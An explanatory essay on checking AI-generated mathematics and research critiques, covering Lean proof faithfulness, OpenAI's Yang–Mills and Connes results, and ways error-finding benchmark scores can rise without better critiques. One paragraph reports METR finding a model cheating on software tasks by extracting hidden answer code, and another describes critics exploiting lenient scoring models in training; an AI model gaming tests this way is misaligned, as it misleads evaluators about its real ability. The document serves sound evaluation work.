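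If a proof passes, the formal statement follows from its definitions and Lean's axioms, provided that the kernel works properly, nobody has added an extra axiom, and the proof doesn't use the placeholder Lean provides for unfinished steps. Lean can list the axioms and placeholders a proof relies on. Kernel bugs are harder to rule out, and Lean has had a *soundness bug*, a fault that can let a false statement pass. Checking the proof again with an independently written kernel makes such a bug much less likely to go unnoticed.

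Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% came with Lean code. Three of the papers without it have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean's kernel is good at catching. But Xena also warns that AI-written Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run these tests systematically for many of OpenAI's papers.

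### Does the formal statement mean what people think?

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements". If someone accidentally defines "even" so that every number counts as even, Lean will accept a proof that 7 is even.

Real mismatches are subtler. The Kepler conjecture, now a theorem, says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe a problem in its formal proof, which bounds the share filled within a radius r by

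π/√18 + c/r.

The intended statement uses one constant c for all arrangements, but the proof allowed a different c for each. If c is 10 for every arrangement, no arrangement can exceed the limit by more than one percentage point at a radius of 1,000. If c is 10,000 for some arrangement, the bound at that radius is 1,074%, which is useless. Both versions still give the 74% limit as the radius grows indefinitely, so the famous result holds either way, but a kernel would accept either version without flagging the difference.

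Kallel and El Louadi separate three questions: whether a proof is valid, whether its formal statement is faithful to the original question, and whether the result is important. A proof assistant's kernel can check only validity. To see how much reading is needed to check faithfulness, they measured ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 MB and the statements to 55.6 KB, so a person checking faithfulness had to read only about 0.26% of the code.

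That small part was still hard to check. The statement files contained 218 new definitions, including some for notions that Lean's shared library, mathlib, might have supplied. Many mathematicians have already examined mathlib's definitions, but a reader has to compare each new one with its standard meaning. OpenAI's records listed the release as "agent-reviewed", meaning an AI had reviewed it. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that a person may also have read the statements without recording it.

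They also point out that a referee who reads a proof line by line has to understand what it is about, and so tends to notice if the statement being proved is wrong. When a computer checks the proof instead, someone has to examine the statement separately.

#### The Connes dispute

One of the August results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says roughly that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. The groups must satisfy the *infinite conjugacy class condition*, and within a day a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups did not. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, other commentators found an apparent error in it, and some suspected that a machine had written it. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi found no public verdict from a specialist who had read the 223-line formal statement.

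They believe reading the statement wouldn't be enough, because the dispute is about whether the proof's argument applies to the groups it constructs. That seems too pessimistic, since they agree that the statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way. If they are right about that and the kernel worked properly, the groups in the Lean proof satisfy the condition, because the kernel checked that they do.

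The critique could still be right about the written paper if the paper's groups differ from those in the Lean proof. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that the model wrote the Lean version after people had prepared the manuscripts, so the two need comparing. The formal counterexample could also fail if another of the statement's 22 definitions is wrong. Kallel and El Louadi single out the definition of *property (T)*, a further condition on the groups, because it considers only objects in one of Lean's size classes. They say an expert has to decide whether this matters, but don't call it a mistake.

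#### Looking for mismatches

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can certify that a statement is faithful to the original question, because it would need a formal version of the question to compare the statement with, and someone would have to confirm that this version was faithful too. That is a good reason to leave the final decision to a person, but programs can still find mistakes that people miss.

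*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives evidence of this. People wrote and reviewed formal versions of 50 published theorems, then Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra searched them for mismatches with the originals. The models found mistakes in 11, which the researchers confirmed and fixed. In seven other cases, the original paper left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The same paper reports that FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had needed 511 corrections by October 2026.

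A statement that is accidentally too strong may be false, and someone may notice the mistake when they find a counterexample or fail to prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the intended theorem, so people may miss the mistake because the proof succeeds.

Several recent tools look for such problems. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) introduces LeanTrail, which searches a Lean project for likely matches to each theorem in a paper and asks a language model whether any of them has the same meaning. An ordinary program then checks whether the matching proof, or anything it relies on, has unfinished steps. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes another tool, claimcheck, which translates formal statements back into ordinary language so that people can compare them with the original. This could fail on famous theorems, because a model may write down the familiar version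 instead of the one in the code.

### The Yang–Mills proof

Quantum Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the theory can be constructed rigorously in four dimensions. The version in ordinary mathematical prose is 1,147 pages long, according to Lausson (2026), in *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*. A committee of five outside physicists, chaired by David Gross, agreed to review it.

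The committee concentrated on the statement. In early November it was checking whether the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean proof agreed with the prose. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory and not something else.

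Suppose someone claims to have constructed the real numbers, and proves that their numbers can be added, multiplied, divided and put in order in the usual way. The proof may be valid, but it doesn't establish the claim, because fractions have all these properties too. One further test is to check for a number whose square is exactly 2, since the real numbers include one and the fractions don't.

Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests for the Yang–Mills construction, and it passed them. The kernel had already verified that the formal theorem followed from its definitions, so the committee did not have to check the validity of a huge argument by eye. The committee then confirmed that the result was the one OpenAI had announced. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, which no kernel could have detected. The associated Millennium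 Prize problem also requires proof of a "mass gap", a minimum energy for the theory's particles, and that part remained open.

The committee withheld the material during its review, which frustrated some mathematicians. Douglas and colleagues thought the weak theorem and missing credits justified a short delay, so that readers would get the proof together with an account of what it establishes. But they said the wider physics community should decide on such a policy. On November 25 they released OpenAI's remaining material, marked as unassessed.

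### Waiting for the outcome

Even a valid proof of the right theorem doesn't show that a physical theory describes nature. Kagan-Kans (2026) points out in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that physics, unlike mathematics, is tied to the real world through experiment. Many claims in medicine, economics and psychology also need empirical evidence.

A successful *replication* shows that a similar study with new data got a similar result, but not why. If both studies used the same biased questionnaire, they may both be wrong in the same way. A failed replication isn't conclusive either. Suppose researchers repeat 200 studies, half of which found real effects, and each new study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. On average, 115 replications would fail, and 20 of those (about 17%) would have missed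 a real effect.

| | Replicates | Fails to replicate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real effects | 80 | 20 |
| 100 false ones | 5 | 95 |

Of the 115 failures, 20 (17%) concern real effects. A critic who predicted all 115 failures would look right every time, but would be wrong to call those 20 effects false.

One outcome can settle whether a forecast that something will definitely happen was right, but judging probability forecasts takes many outcomes. Suppose certain events each have an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 80% while another says 60%. The second forecaster is worse but still gets the better Brier score whenever an event doesn't happen, which is one time in five. The first forecaster's average lead is 0.04 points per question, and it takes about 64 unrelated questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error. Sixty-four questions about the same election would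 provide much less evidence, because their outcomes depend on one another.

Researchers can avoid the wait by asking a model about past events, but it may have read what happened. People may also prevent the outcome that would have tested a warning. If a critic says a website will crash under heavy traffic and the owners add more servers, they can't tell from the site's survival whether the critic was right. They could find out by sending the same traffic to a copy of the old system.

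### Turning a critique into a check

A claimed bug is often the easiest critique to check, because the critic can supply a test that the program fails. For the median function, the test would check that it returns 2 for the input 3, 1, 2.

1. Someone runs the test on the original program and confirms that it fails for the reason the critic gave, not because of a missing file, for example.
2. They fix the suspected bug, change nothing else, and confirm that the test now passes.
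3. A person decides whether the expected result is what the program is supposed to produce.

A test can demonstrate behaviour that nobody considers a bug. If a critic shows that a function crashes on an empty list, but its documentation forbids empty lists, the criticism may be wrong even though the crash is real. A critic may also be right without a failing test, since some bugs appear only on certain machines or when two events happen at almost the same moment.

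Other critiques can be checked in similar ways, though people usually have something left to decide.

| Critique | Possible check | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| A lemma is false | Find a counterexample and compute it | Whether the lemma was written as intended |
| A table doesn't match the data | Run the analysis again | Whether these are the right data and code |
| A proof leaves out a step | Try to prove the step in Lean | Whether the original proof needed to include it |
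| An effect isn't real | Repeat the study | Whether the new study is similar enough |
| A paper fails to credit earlier work | None that settles it | How much the paper owes to that work |
| A result is unimportant | None | Nearly everything |

A check can test a slightly different claim from the one the critic made. For example, a critic may say that a written proof is missing a step. If someone then proves the step in Lean, the objection no longer casts doubt on the theorem, but the critic was still right that the written proof had a gap. If nobody manages to prove the step, it may be false or just difficult, and a proof of its negation would show that it is false.

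A computation can settle some comments on a paper but not others on the same paper. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Kagan-Kans that he sends one of his old papers to GPT-6 Astra every day, and that it has comments on nearly all of them. He can often check a claim that a formula is off by a factor of two by computing a specific case, but he has to judge for himself whether the paper overlooks a more natural way to think about the problem.

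## Why can a benchmark score rise when critiques have not improved?

A computer can settle only some of a critic's objections, so people usually judge critics by their benchmark scores. Some of those scores have risen very fast. The CRED benchmark tests how well AI systems find errors in economics papers that evaluate policies. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that recall on CRED, the share of errors found, was around 30% in early 2025. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

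Much of that rise is probably real progress. But a critic's recall can also go up because the critic writes more or has seen the test, or for several other reasons unrelated to the quality of its critiques.

### The CRED benchmark

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, economists at the University of Zurich, built CRED to find out how far they could trust an AI system to review papers. Between January and April 2026, their project, Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), used AI to write 1,000 papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. Paying people to review them all would have been too expensive.

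They wrote a codebook, the Classification of Research Errors and Defects, which sorts the errors such a paper can contain into types. Then they measured how often AI systems detect errors of those types. For example, a paper might claim that it used data from the US Census Bureau, ran a certain kind of regression, and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of these claims is true or false, and a good critic should catch a false one.

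By September 2026 they had tested 80 configurations on papers with a single listed error, and the 99% figure comes from those tests. By then, the cheapest way to reach 50% recall cost about one-ninetieth of what it had a year earlier.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 18 of the configurations and found that recall falls when a paper contains more than one error. Having more errors to find doesn't by itself lower recall. If finding one error has no effect on finding the other, a critic that catches 90% of single errors should also catch 90% of the errors in papers with two. But if it stops looking after finding one, it will find one error in 99% of the papers and never a second, so its recall will drop to just under 50%.

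This matters because the papers that most need checking may contain many errors. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in *The Economist* that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI verifier on all 1,000 APE papers. The verifier reported errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them.

How many of the 842 flagged papers have a severe error depends on the verifier's false alarm rate. If it flags 99% of papers that have a severe error and 10% of those that don't, about 83% of all the papers checked have one. If it flags 50% of the papers without one, the share is 70%, and if it flags 80% of them, the share is only 22%. High recall doesn't rule out the last case. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert adjudicate findings to measure precision, but those findings came from Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it, so there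 is no precision figure for the verifier with 99% recall.

*The Economist* also had Refine, a company that checks research, examine 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026. Several AI models flagged 4,158 issues, a person reviewed the serious ones, and about one paper in ten had a grave error. The article warns against comparing these results directly with the 842. One reason for caution is that the human check may have removed false alarms from the journal papers' total.

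Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the systems' confidence scores are too poorly *calibrated* to show when a paper needs no human review. If a well-calibrated critic is 98% sure that each of 500 papers is sound, about 10 of them will be flawed. If the critic is overconfident and 15% of them are flawed, reviewers who trust its scores will leave 75 flawed papers unread. The critic could have the same overall recall in both cases. In 2025, Son and colleagues tested models on real errors in published papers and found that the models' confidence was low for everything, which also doesn't help someone decide what to read.

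### Evidence that the skill is real

If models have become better at finding errors in economics papers, the improvement should appear in tests that share nothing with CRED. In one such test, which Cowen also quotes, Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. When the AI's results differed from the originals, the AI and the human researchers were at fault about equally often. With better models, the fault lay more often with the humans. Nobody planted the errors in the original papers, and the models couldn't have found them by learning a codebook.

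Results were much worse in another test. Alexis Akira Toda, an economist at Emory University, asked Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and Refine to check four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. According to the abstract quoted in *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), no model located a true error without substantial human guidance, though ChatGPT Pro, which did best, sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs.

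Four papers is a small sample, and a critic that finds half of such errors would miss all four about 6% of the time. But a critic with 99% recall on errors like these would almost never miss all four, and Toda's results appeared only a month before the 99% result. The most likely explanation is that the two tests measure rather different things. Toda's papers contain mathematical arguments, while CRED covers empirical work, where many errors are mismatches between a claim and the data or code.

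### More findings per critique

A critic can raise its recall just by reporting more. Suppose a paper has one planted error, and each finding has a 15% chance of hitting it if the earlier findings have missed. The chance that a critique with n findings catches the error is

1 − 0.85ⁿ.

Recall rises from 39% with three findings to 80% with ten and about 99% with 28, even though the later findings are no better than the first. Producing 28 findings is plausible, since Refine's check of the journal papers flagged about 42 issues per paper.

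In practice, extra findings help less than this because many repeat earlier ones. *Error Discovery on 30 artifacts*, a results table on the benchmark-tracking website Wizwand, gives figures for one-round and two-round versions of a review method.

| Average per item | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 9.3 | 18.4 |
| True findings | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| False alarms | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Duplicates | 1.4 | 5.6 |
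| Precision | 29.7% | 16.8% |
| Recall | 52.9% | 62% |

The second round raised recall by nine points, but it also gave the reader nine more findings to check per item. Of these nine, four or five are false alarms, about four are duplicates, and on average 0.5 are new and true. The extra checking may be worthwhile if a missed error would do serious harm, but it would be wrong to say that the critiques got better.

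Researchers can control for longer lists of findings by scoring the same number from every critic. Xi and colleagues do this in FLAWS by having each model rank its suspicions and scoring only the top ten. Reporting recall after one, three and ten findings would be even more informative. If a new critic beats an old one at ten but not at one, it probably lists more suspicions but is no better at judging which are right. Researchers should set the limit well above the number of errors they planted, so that it doesn't penalize a thorough critic.

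### Learning how the benchmark works

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott say that their codebook doesn't cover every error, and that they measure detection only within its categories. Once a codebook is public, developers can train a critic on its error types, and users can paste the list into a prompt. Recall on those types will then rise, which is useful, but recall on other types may stay the same or fall.

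To check whether a higher score reflects better critiques, researchers can keep some error types secret and report recall on them separately. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott expect to revise their codebook periodically, much as doctors revise the International Classification of Diseases. A revision that adds error types would allow a similar test with little extra work, because nobody can have trained existing critics on the new entries. Much lower recall on the new types would suggest that the critics had learned the old list rather than how to find errors in general. But the new types might also be harder, so it would help to have people attempt both.

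A critic may also learn to recognise planted errors by their style. When a language model rewrites a paragraph to insert an error, it may make the prose smoother or write numbers differently. A critic could then point to the right paragraph without noticing what is wrong with it. Xi and colleagues tried to avoid such traces when they built FLAWS.

A critic may flag a planted error because it reacts to the style of the model that wrote it. To test for this, researchers can have the same model rewrite other paragraphs without changing the meaning, then count how often the critic flags those. Suppose the critic flags 80% of the paragraphs with planted errors and 50% of the harmless rewrites. If the style alone triggers a flag half the time, the critic is recognising only about 60% of the errors, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Untouched paragraphs wouldn't reveal the problem, since they aren't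 written in that model's style.

### Leaked papers and answers

*Contamination* means that a model has seen test material during training, which can raise its score a great deal. A critic that remembers 40% of the errors in a benchmark and can find half of the rest by itself will score 70%. Toda names contamination as a complication because the errors in those four papers were already known.

Even if the planted errors are kept secret, a model may find them by remembering the original sentences from a public paper and noticing what changed. This requires no understanding of the argument and won't help the model critique a new paper. Using papers that are unpublished, or that appeared after the model's training ended, keeps the model from having seen either the errors or the original text.

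Litvak published the altered psychology papers along with the planted errors, and acknowledges that doing so "kills" the benchmark's usefulness, but says anyone can find ten new papers and repeat the exercise. This seems right, and the new papers could also serve as a control. If a critic does much better on the old papers than on new ones prepared the same way, it has probably seen the old ones. Testing older critics on both sets would help check whether the new papers are harder.

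A score can also rise because the model finds the answers during the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR says the measured score depends heavily on how it detects and treats such attempts. These tasks did not involve reviewing papers, but any critic that can run code might find an answer key left within reach. The remedy is to store the key elsewhere and read a sample of the transcripts.

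### Wording that earns credit

A scoring model wrongly credits some kinds of writing more often than others. Suppose two critics each find exactly half of the errors, and the scoring model credits each with 90% of the errors it found. The older critic writes narrow comments and is wrongly credited with 5% of the errors it missed. The newer one adds broad remarks, such as that the comparison group may be unsuitable, which loosely fit many planted errors, so it is credited with 20% of the errors it missed. Observed recall rises from 47.5% for the older critic to 55% for the newer one.

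Correcting for the scoring model's mistakes, as Teo and colleagues did, would bring both back to 50%. But the correction works only if researchers measure those mistakes separately for each critic, because error rates from last year's critics may not apply to this year's. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the automatic checks that developers use for training, similarly recommends measuring a checker's errors on the outputs of the model being trained, and continuing to measure them as training goes on.

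The problem gets worse if developers use the scoring model's scores as a training reward. *Checking the Checkers* warns that GRPO, a common training method, amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including its false positives. A critic that happens to produce a phrase the scoring model scores highly will learn to repeat it across its critiques.

One test is to score the critiques against the wrong papers. A critique of paper A can't have identified an error planted in paper B, so it should get no credit for that error. If the newer critic gets more credit on this test than the older one, part of its lead comes from vague wording. Researchers can also have a person rewrite the findings in one plain style and see whether the ranking changes.

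### Knowing that there is an error

In many benchmarks, every paper contains an error, and the prompt may say so. A critic can then find the error partly by elimination. Suppose one step of a ten-step proof is wrong. A critic that can confirm eight of the steps can guess between the other two and be right half the time, even if it understands neither. Without the hint, it could honestly report only that it couldn't confirm two of the steps.

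The hint also removes the hardest part of the task, deciding whether anything is wrong at all. A critic can pick the most suspicious sentence in any paper. Doing so raises recall without penalty in a benchmark where every paper is flawed, but in ordinary use it produces a false alarm for every sound paper.

Researchers can deal with this by mixing in unaltered papers and not telling the critic how many there are. They should then report how often the critic raises a serious objection to each kind. If it does so for 95% of the altered papers and 90% of the unaltered ones, it has shown very little ability to tell them apart. Some of the papers may already have contained errors, but those should be about equally common in both groups if researchers choose at random which papers to alter.

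In Toda's experiment, models that failed to locate errors alone could sometimes produce a counterexample when given guidance. Toda concludes that a competent person working with a leading model can outperform current peer review, but that AI can't yet refute economic theory by itself. A benchmark whose prompts contain such guidance measures something closer to what a person and a model can do together than to what the model can do alone.

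### Chance

Luck can't explain a rise from 30% to 99%, but it can explain many of the smaller gains that companies advertise. If a critic finds 80% of 200 planted errors, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = 0.055,

or about 5.5 points either way. Its long-run recall could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. The margin is wider if the 200 errors come from only a few papers, because a critic that misreads one paper may miss several errors at once.

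Comparing two critics error by error is better than comparing their totals. Suppose critic A finds 160 of the 200 errors and critic B finds 168. If B found nine errors that A missed, and A found one that B missed, a split that lopsided would occur by luck only about 2% of the time. If B instead found 30 that A missed, and A found 22 that B missed, a gap of eight or more would occur by luck about a third of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart from a leaderboard that shows only totals.

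Picking the top scorer from a long list of critics adds another source of luck. If 80 critics all had a true recall of 80%, and their luck on the 200 errors was independent, the best of them would score about 87%. Reporting that score as the state of the art would overstate the critic's recall by about seven points. If tested again on new errors, the same critic would score about 80%.

### When scores approach 100%

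A benchmark is *saturated* when the leading systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. If a critic finds 99 of 100 errors, its true recall could be anywhere from about 94.6% to almost 100%. To show with 95% confidence that a critic misses fewer than one error in 1,000, evaluators would have to test it on about 3,000 errors and see no misses. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's rule of thumb that each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes roughly as much work as all the earlier ones together.

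A high average can also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants, and scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. So the models could answer every kind of question but occasionally got one wrong, rather than always failing on a few impossible questions.

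Randomly scattered mistakes can produce a drop like this. A model that is right 97% of the time, with mistakes at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the drop would probably be smaller on easy questions in general. Still, someone who relies on a model for thousands of routine decisions needs the stricter four-in-a-row figure.

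The same distinction matters for critics. One critic might have a 90% chance of catching any given error, while another always catches the same 90% of errors and never the other 10%. Both have a recall of 90%. Running the first critic twice raises its recall to 99%, but rerunning the other adds nothing. To tell them apart, researchers have to run each critic several times on the same papers, as Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott have done for ten configurations. The models that Son and colleagues tested in 2025 rarely found the same error again across eight runs, so the result of a single run depended partly on chance.

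### Does the score measure what its name claims?

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Validity*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook, separates two kinds of generalisation that people often confuse: from the questions in a test to similar questions, and from the test to the ability it is named after.

Planting another 1,000 errors from CRED's codebook would not help show whether a critic with a high score is good at finding what is wrong with policy research. Litvak acknowledges that the psychology benchmark has the same limitation. Litvak also did not check every planted error by hand.

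The chapter discusses a strict definition under which a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. By that standard, recall without a limit on findings is a poor measure of skill at spotting errors, because the score also depends on how many findings a critic lists. It may be a good measure of how many errors the critique mentions, but whether people want to know that depends on who has to read the critique.

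The chapter also explains that no single statistic can establish validity, because different causes can produce the same pattern of scores. If newer critics are more skilful and also report more findings, recall will rise with each release, and researchers cannot tell from the scores alone how much each cause contributed. They have to hold one cause fixed, for instance by limiting the number of findings. Even then, they can only build a case for validity from several kinds of evidence.

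CRED scores support a narrow claim fairly well but a broad one only weakly. The best models now catch nearly all errors of the listed types in papers with one such error. The reproductions by Kohler and colleagues make it more believable that part of this skill carries over to real research. But an author whose paper gets no objections from Codex 5.6 Sol can't conclude from this that the paper is 99% likely to be sound, because that probability depends on how common errors are, which types they belong to, and how many each paper has.

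### What a flawed benchmark can still do

None of these faults makes a benchmark useless. Many affect all critics to a similar degree. If a lenient scoring model gives every critic five extra points, the ranking doesn't change. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of the models that evaluate robots' behaviour, argues more generally that a score's errors tend to average out when researchers use it to compare candidates that nobody produced with the score in mind.

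According to the same survey, this stops working when developers use the score as a training reward. They are then in effect searching for behaviour that scores well, and they will find behaviour that the score wrongly rewards. Even one rare scoring mistake can then ruin the score. So a benchmark may rank critics correctly in its first year and wrongly in its third, with the same papers and scoring model, because developers have started training on it.

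Faults in a benchmark's answer key can also change the ranking of models without any training. *Verifying the Verifiers* compared 13 fact-checking models on examples from 14 benchmarks. About 16% of the examples had ambiguous or incorrect labels, which substantially influenced the ranking.

Low scores are often easier to interpret than high ones. Extra findings, leaked papers, hints and a lenient scoring model all raise recall. If a critic still scores badly with such help, it is probably bad, unless the answer key is wrong or the scoring model is too strict. In early 2025, the best systems missed more than two-thirds of the errors on CRED. That was reason enough not to rely on them, even without settling what the benchmark measured.

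## Do better-scoring critics lead to better judgments and better work?

A benchmark scores the text of a critique, but people want critiques they can use. Researchers can test this directly by measuring whether a critique helps a person judge an answer more accurately, or helps a person or model repair it. Developers can also train a model with a critic's help and see whether the model improves. A critique that is good for one of these purposes may be useless for another. For example, if a critique only marks step 7 of a proof as wrong, a reader can reject the proof but may not know how to fix it.

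### Helping people find flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment of this kind at OpenAI. Paid reviewers were asked to list the flaws in short summaries. For each summary, some reviewers worked alone and others saw up to eight critiques written by a model. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws in about the same time.

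Some of the extra flaws might not have been real, since a reviewer can accept a plausible but mistaken critique. Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, then asked the same writers to judge whether the reviewers' findings were valid. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers accepted about the same share of findings with critiques (71%) as without (73%). But reviewers with critiques reported more findings, so valid findings rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

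Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily mean judging better. Reviewers who saw critiques also rated the model's own summaries lower (4.9 instead of 5.6 out of 7), but nobody knew what ratings those summaries deserved.

### Sandwiching

*Sandwiching* avoids this problem by using questions whose answers experts know. Non-experts answer the questions with a model's help, and researchers compare their answers with the experts'. The method is called sandwiching because the model knows more than the non-experts but less than the experts. If a way of using the model works on these questions, it might also work on questions that no expert can answer.

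Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, trace the idea to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. In a 2022 test by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and were less optimistic. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Longer conversations may have been about harder questions, but Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model.

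When a person answers the questions they know and uses a model's answers for the rest, the two can score higher together than either would alone, without anyone catching a mistake. Suppose the model answers 70% of questions correctly, and the person knows the answers to 40%, unrelated to which ones the model gets right. Together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%. If the model already gets right every question the person knows, they score only 70%. The gain from combining their answers will shrink as models learn more.

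Recchia and colleagues chose questions that their 192 participants were unlikely to know. GPT-4 answered 75% of them correctly, so a participant who copied every answer would score 75%, and a method of checking the answers is only worthwhile if it beats that. Half of the participants read arguments for both possible answers before talking to the model. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

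In a second study, participants searched the internet to check GPT-4's answers, and one group also got research guidance from GPT-4. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

A persuasive critic can do more harm than a clumsy one. Recchia and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers assigned a model an answer to argue for, and the assigned answer was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, which made their judgments less accurate.

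### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

How much a critic helps also depends on which parts of its output people see. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested an AI fact-checker built at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The checker classified 87.7% of them correctly, while people working alone averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote among people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's votes for those sentences and the checker's classifications for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

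Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. People trusted the checker too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. (The contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques likewise left in some of its false alarms.) Showing only search results and quotations worked better, because it helped people when the checker was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. To reach that figure, people must have judged about 85% of the 280 sentences correctly.

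As people gained practice, evidence alone stopped helping them, and the kinds of help that pushed them towards a verdict began to make them less accurate. A test on beginners can therefore overstate how useful a critic will be to experienced reviewers.

Such mixed results are common. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to outperform both when the people alone were better than the AI alone.

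A shared critique can also make people agree without making them right. In a study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper and four readers can't establish much, but we would expect this narrower spread if the critique had steered all four towards the same issues.

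### The ICLR trial

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a far larger experiment, in which the AI criticised the reviews rather than the papers. ICLR, a machine learning conference, received 44,831 reviews for 2025, and the researchers randomly selected half of them for feedback. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for vague comments, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. For 18,946 reviews, it sent the reviewer private suggestions, which they were free to ignore.

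Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 updated reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues drew these 100 from cases where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the typical improvement was probably smaller. Authors' replies to reviews in the feedback group were also 6% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

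The trial is good evidence that AI feedback gets reviewers to revise, and fairly good evidence that it makes their comments more specific. It wasn't designed to test whether their judgments became more accurate, which would have required knowing which papers deserved acceptance. The system also seldom corrected misunderstandings, because it could do so only when it was certain of the mistake and could quote the passage that proved it.

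### Repairing the answer

RealCritic, a 2025 benchmark by Tang and colleagues, scores a critique by whether it leads to a correct answer. A model receives a problem and another model's solution, which is right about half the time. It writes a critique followed by a corrected solution, and gets a point if the final answer matches the answer key. A model that approved every solution would score about 50%.

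The table gives average scores over eight sets of problems, mostly in mathematics and science.

| Model | Solving alone | After critiquing its own solution | After critiquing another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
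| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |

All six models beat 50% when they critiqued another model's solutions, but five of the six became less accurate when they critiqued their own. Much of this drop came from changing correct solutions to incorrect ones. These models are now old, but any critic that raises false alarms can cause the same problem.

Corrections can lower accuracy when most answers start out right, as can repeated audits of an answer key. If revisions prompted by a critic fix 30% of wrong answers but make 20% of right ones wrong, accuracy would rise to 55% if it started at 50%, but fall to 75% if it started at 90%.

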